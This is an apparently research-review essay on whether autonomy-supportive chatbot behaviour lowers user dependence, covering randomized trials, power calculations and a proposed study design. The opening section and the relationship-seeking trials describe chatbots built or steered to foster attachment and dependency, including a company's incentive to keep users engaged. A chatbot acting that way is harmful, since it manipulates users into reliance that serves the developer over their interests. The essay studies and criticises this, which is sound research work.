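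Helpers can also have reasons to keep people dependent. Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, proposes that powerful groups sometimes give dependency-oriented help to establish dominance over weaker ones. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason to prefer the same kind of help.

*The Right Support*, a dissertation, combines the two theories to examine how empowering and disempowering help affect the three needs. Its first study gave 1,163 undergraduates scenarios about help and measured whether they would accept it. Accepting help is different from being unable to do without it, so that study didn't test the final step either.

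### How large an effect to expect

Even if every step works, the overall effect could be small. In the puzzle lessons, praise that marked progress correlated at 0.38 with students' sense of autonomy. Suppose that a supportive chatbot behavior has the same link with users' felt autonomy, and that felt autonomy correlates at −0.30 with dependence. The second figure is an assumption, though it is close to the strength of some survey links between frustrated needs and problematic use. If the behavior affects dependence only through felt autonomy, the implied correlation between the behavior and dependence is

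0.38 × (−0.30) ≈ −0.11.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3

people, where z is r after a standard transformation that barely changes small values. With the unrounded correlation of 0.114, z is 0.1145, so n is about 600. Halving either of the original correlations would roughly quadruple this.

The number of people a trial needs depends on how much the training changes the chatbot. If two versions differ in supportiveness by one standard deviation, users' dependence should differ by 0.114 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 1,200 people per version, or 2,400 in total. If the versions differ by two standard deviations, as observers' ratings of lessons did in several of the teacher trials, about 600 people in total would again be enough.

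This estimate doesn't account for need density. If the behavior also makes the chatbot harder to leave, the two effects could cancel out, and a developer who measured only felt autonomy would still report success.

Trials that measure severe outcomes need far more people because those outcomes are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. A trial with 600 people would include about one such user. A developer would need about 31,000 people per version to detect a drop from 0.15% to 0.075%. Heightened attachment isn't always harmful, so an effect on harmful dependence could be even harder to detect.

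### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The most widely discussed trial of dependence on a chatbot is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence on AI, problematic use, loneliness and time spent with other people.

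The assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who used the chatbot more each day did report more dependence, problematic use and loneliness, and less time with others. But they chose how much extra time to spend using it, so dependence may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round.

This trial didn't test autonomy support, because no group received a chatbot that offered more choices or applied less pressure. It could also have missed a small effect. If the three topic groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The expected effect of a chatbot one standard deviation more supportive is only half that size.

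The final sample was also selective. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, and most of those they excluded had missed daily tasks or surveys, or had used the chatbot too little. Someone who got bored with the chatbot and stopped using it would therefore be excluded, even though people who lose interest are unlikely to become dependent.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same data to look at whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. They asked about AI and humans separately, so people could choose both:

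| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in humans. People in the open-ended group, who could talk about anything, also became more willing to use AI.

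However, the personal group's willingness to choose AI was already 11 percentage points higher than the non-personal group's before the month began. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large with groups of this size. The exclusions may have caused it, for example if people who disliked AI were more likely to give up on daily personal chats. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but the groups may still have differed in other ways.

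Acknowledging someone's feelings is standard advice for supporting autonomy, but it was associated with the shift toward AI. For each additional standard deviation in how often ChatGPT validated a user's feelings, the odds that the user would later choose AI were about twice as high. Frequent empathy was associated with lower odds of choosing a human. These results suggest that this kind of autonomy support could increase reliance.

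This is only a correlation, though. ChatGPT probably offered more sympathy to people who were more upset, and upset people may turn to AI for other reasons. This explanation is more plausible because users to whom ChatGPT more often suggested other sources of support also became more likely to prefer AI, and those suggestions seem unlikely to have drawn them to the chatbot.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with a partner assigned at random. Of the 944 people in the main analysis, those who chose AI and got it rated the conversation best. An LLM judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen AI, so getting their choice apparently changed how people experienced the same kind of support.

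But the conversation affected what people wanted next, whatever they had first chosen. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The human alternative was a stranger, and people were asked right after the conversation, so the effect might be smaller with a friend or fade over time. Still, giving people a choice of helper doesn't seem to stop the helper from shaping their later choices.

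### Trials of relationship-seeking chatbots

Larger trials have changed the chatbot's behavior itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and tried to build a relationship with the user.

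In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later.

The table shows differences found in the main trial, in points on 100-point scales. The first column compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, and the second compares emotional with political topics.

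| Measure | Relationship-seeking | Emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking also raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points. The effects on attachment tended to peak with the moderately relationship-seeking version, because the most intense one put people off. Memory made little difference.

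The reliance measure covered following the chatbot's advice, using its information, and wanting to discuss problems with it between conversations. None of these is harmful in itself. Emotional topics may also have had a large effect on reliance partly because they were compared with debates about government policy, which give people little personal advice to follow.

Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency in how each person's feelings changed over the month. They sorted people into four groups according to whether their liking for the chatbot rose or fell and whether their sadness when conversations ended rose or fell. About 23% of people were in the dependency group, which meant they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when conversations ended. However, random ups and downs could easily have put about a quarter of people in each group.

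The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more in every 11. The relationship-seeking result was significant only in a one-sided test or at a slightly looser threshold (one-sided p = 0.025).

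At the end of the month, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. That was about twice the rate in the single-conversation trial, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones, so this behavioral measure gives weaker support than the questionnaires do.

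Despite the attachment, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Discussing emotional topics for a month led to slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who discussed politics ended up in better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that those who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit.

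These trials don't test autonomy support either, because warmth and simulated friendship appeal to the need for relatedness. But they show that changing how a chatbot behaves can change how attached people become to it. People found the colder versions just as helpful on average, and those versions became more engaging over the month. A developer could therefore reduce attachment without making the chatbot less useful.

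They also strengthen the case against rewarding chatbots for high scores on questionnaire items such as "I feel understood", because feeling understood was the attachment measure that relationship-seeking behavior raised most. A developer who chose the chatbot version that scored best on that item could end up with one that made people sadder to leave it.

Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is another randomized trial of companion chatbots, with 183 participants. It studied how seeing a chatbot as humanlike affects people's social lives. It did not study what happens when the chatbot respects their choices.

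### Trials of supportive chatbots

Some researchers have built chatbots that offer more of the support described by self-determination theory. Their trials provide evidence about the first steps by which this support might lower harmful dependence, but not about whether it does.

In Jiang and colleagues' study of couples, partners revealed more about themselves when the chatbot offered choices, reasons and warmth than when it only asked questions. Couples felt less pressured to have such conversations after using any of the three chatbots, including the basic one, so the extra support did not clearly cause that change. The researchers measured what happened between the partners, not whether they came to need the chatbot. A good test of dependence would be whether couples could keep supporting each other without it.

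Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, randomly assigned 543 people to one of five chatbots that helped them set personal goals:

- a basic version that asked two fixed questions
- a scripted version that guided people step by step
- guidance plus suggestions, which gave examples before people answered
- guidance plus feedback, which commented on what people had written
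- guidance, suggestions and feedback together

Guidance and feedback helped people write more specific goals and better plans, while suggestions made no clear difference. Feedback may have worked better than suggestions because people had to try first. This explanation fits self-determination theory's account of competence, and giving feedback after a first attempt is a promising way for a chatbot to help without taking over.

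However, none of the features made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act on them. A developer who judged a chatbot only by the quality of the finished plan would miss this. The trial also didn't test whether people could later set good goals without the chatbot, which would be a simple way to measure reliance.

*A Self-Determination Theory-based Career Counseling Chatbot* (Han, Park and Seo, 2025) compared a career counselling chatbot designed around the three needs with an ordinary one. The needs-based chatbot did more to reduce students' difficulties with career decisions, but students were not significantly more engaged with it. With only 20 students, the study would have missed anything but a very large difference in engagement, so it is weak evidence that support can help people without making them more engaged with the chatbot.

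### A direct test

No published human trial appears to have measured both how much autonomy support people received from a chatbot and how dependent on it they later became. Manir and Oates scored replies for autonomy support and dependency risk, but only in artificial conversations. They acknowledge that dependency is hard to measure reliably in real conversations, and suggest that future systems could learn from long-term outcomes.

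A direct test could randomly assign people to an ordinary chatbot, a version of it that applies less pressure, or a version that applies less pressure and also offers more support. Comparing the last two would show whether support adds anything once pressure is reduced. All three should be equally warm, since otherwise a difference in attachment could come from warmth alone.

The researchers should measure each step in order, for example perceived support after a week, need satisfaction after a month and dependence after three months. To measure dependence, they could ask people to go a week without the chatbot and then do a task they normally use it for. A student might write an essay alone, and someone who uses the chatbot for reassurance might try to make an ordinary decision without it. The analysis should include everyone assigned to each version, even people who quit, because one version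 may be easier to quit than another.

Measuring each step would also help explain a disappointing result. If users never felt more supported, the training failed, and the trial would provide little evidence about the theory. If they felt more supported, freer and more capable, but were just as dependent three months later, need satisfaction was not enough to protect them.
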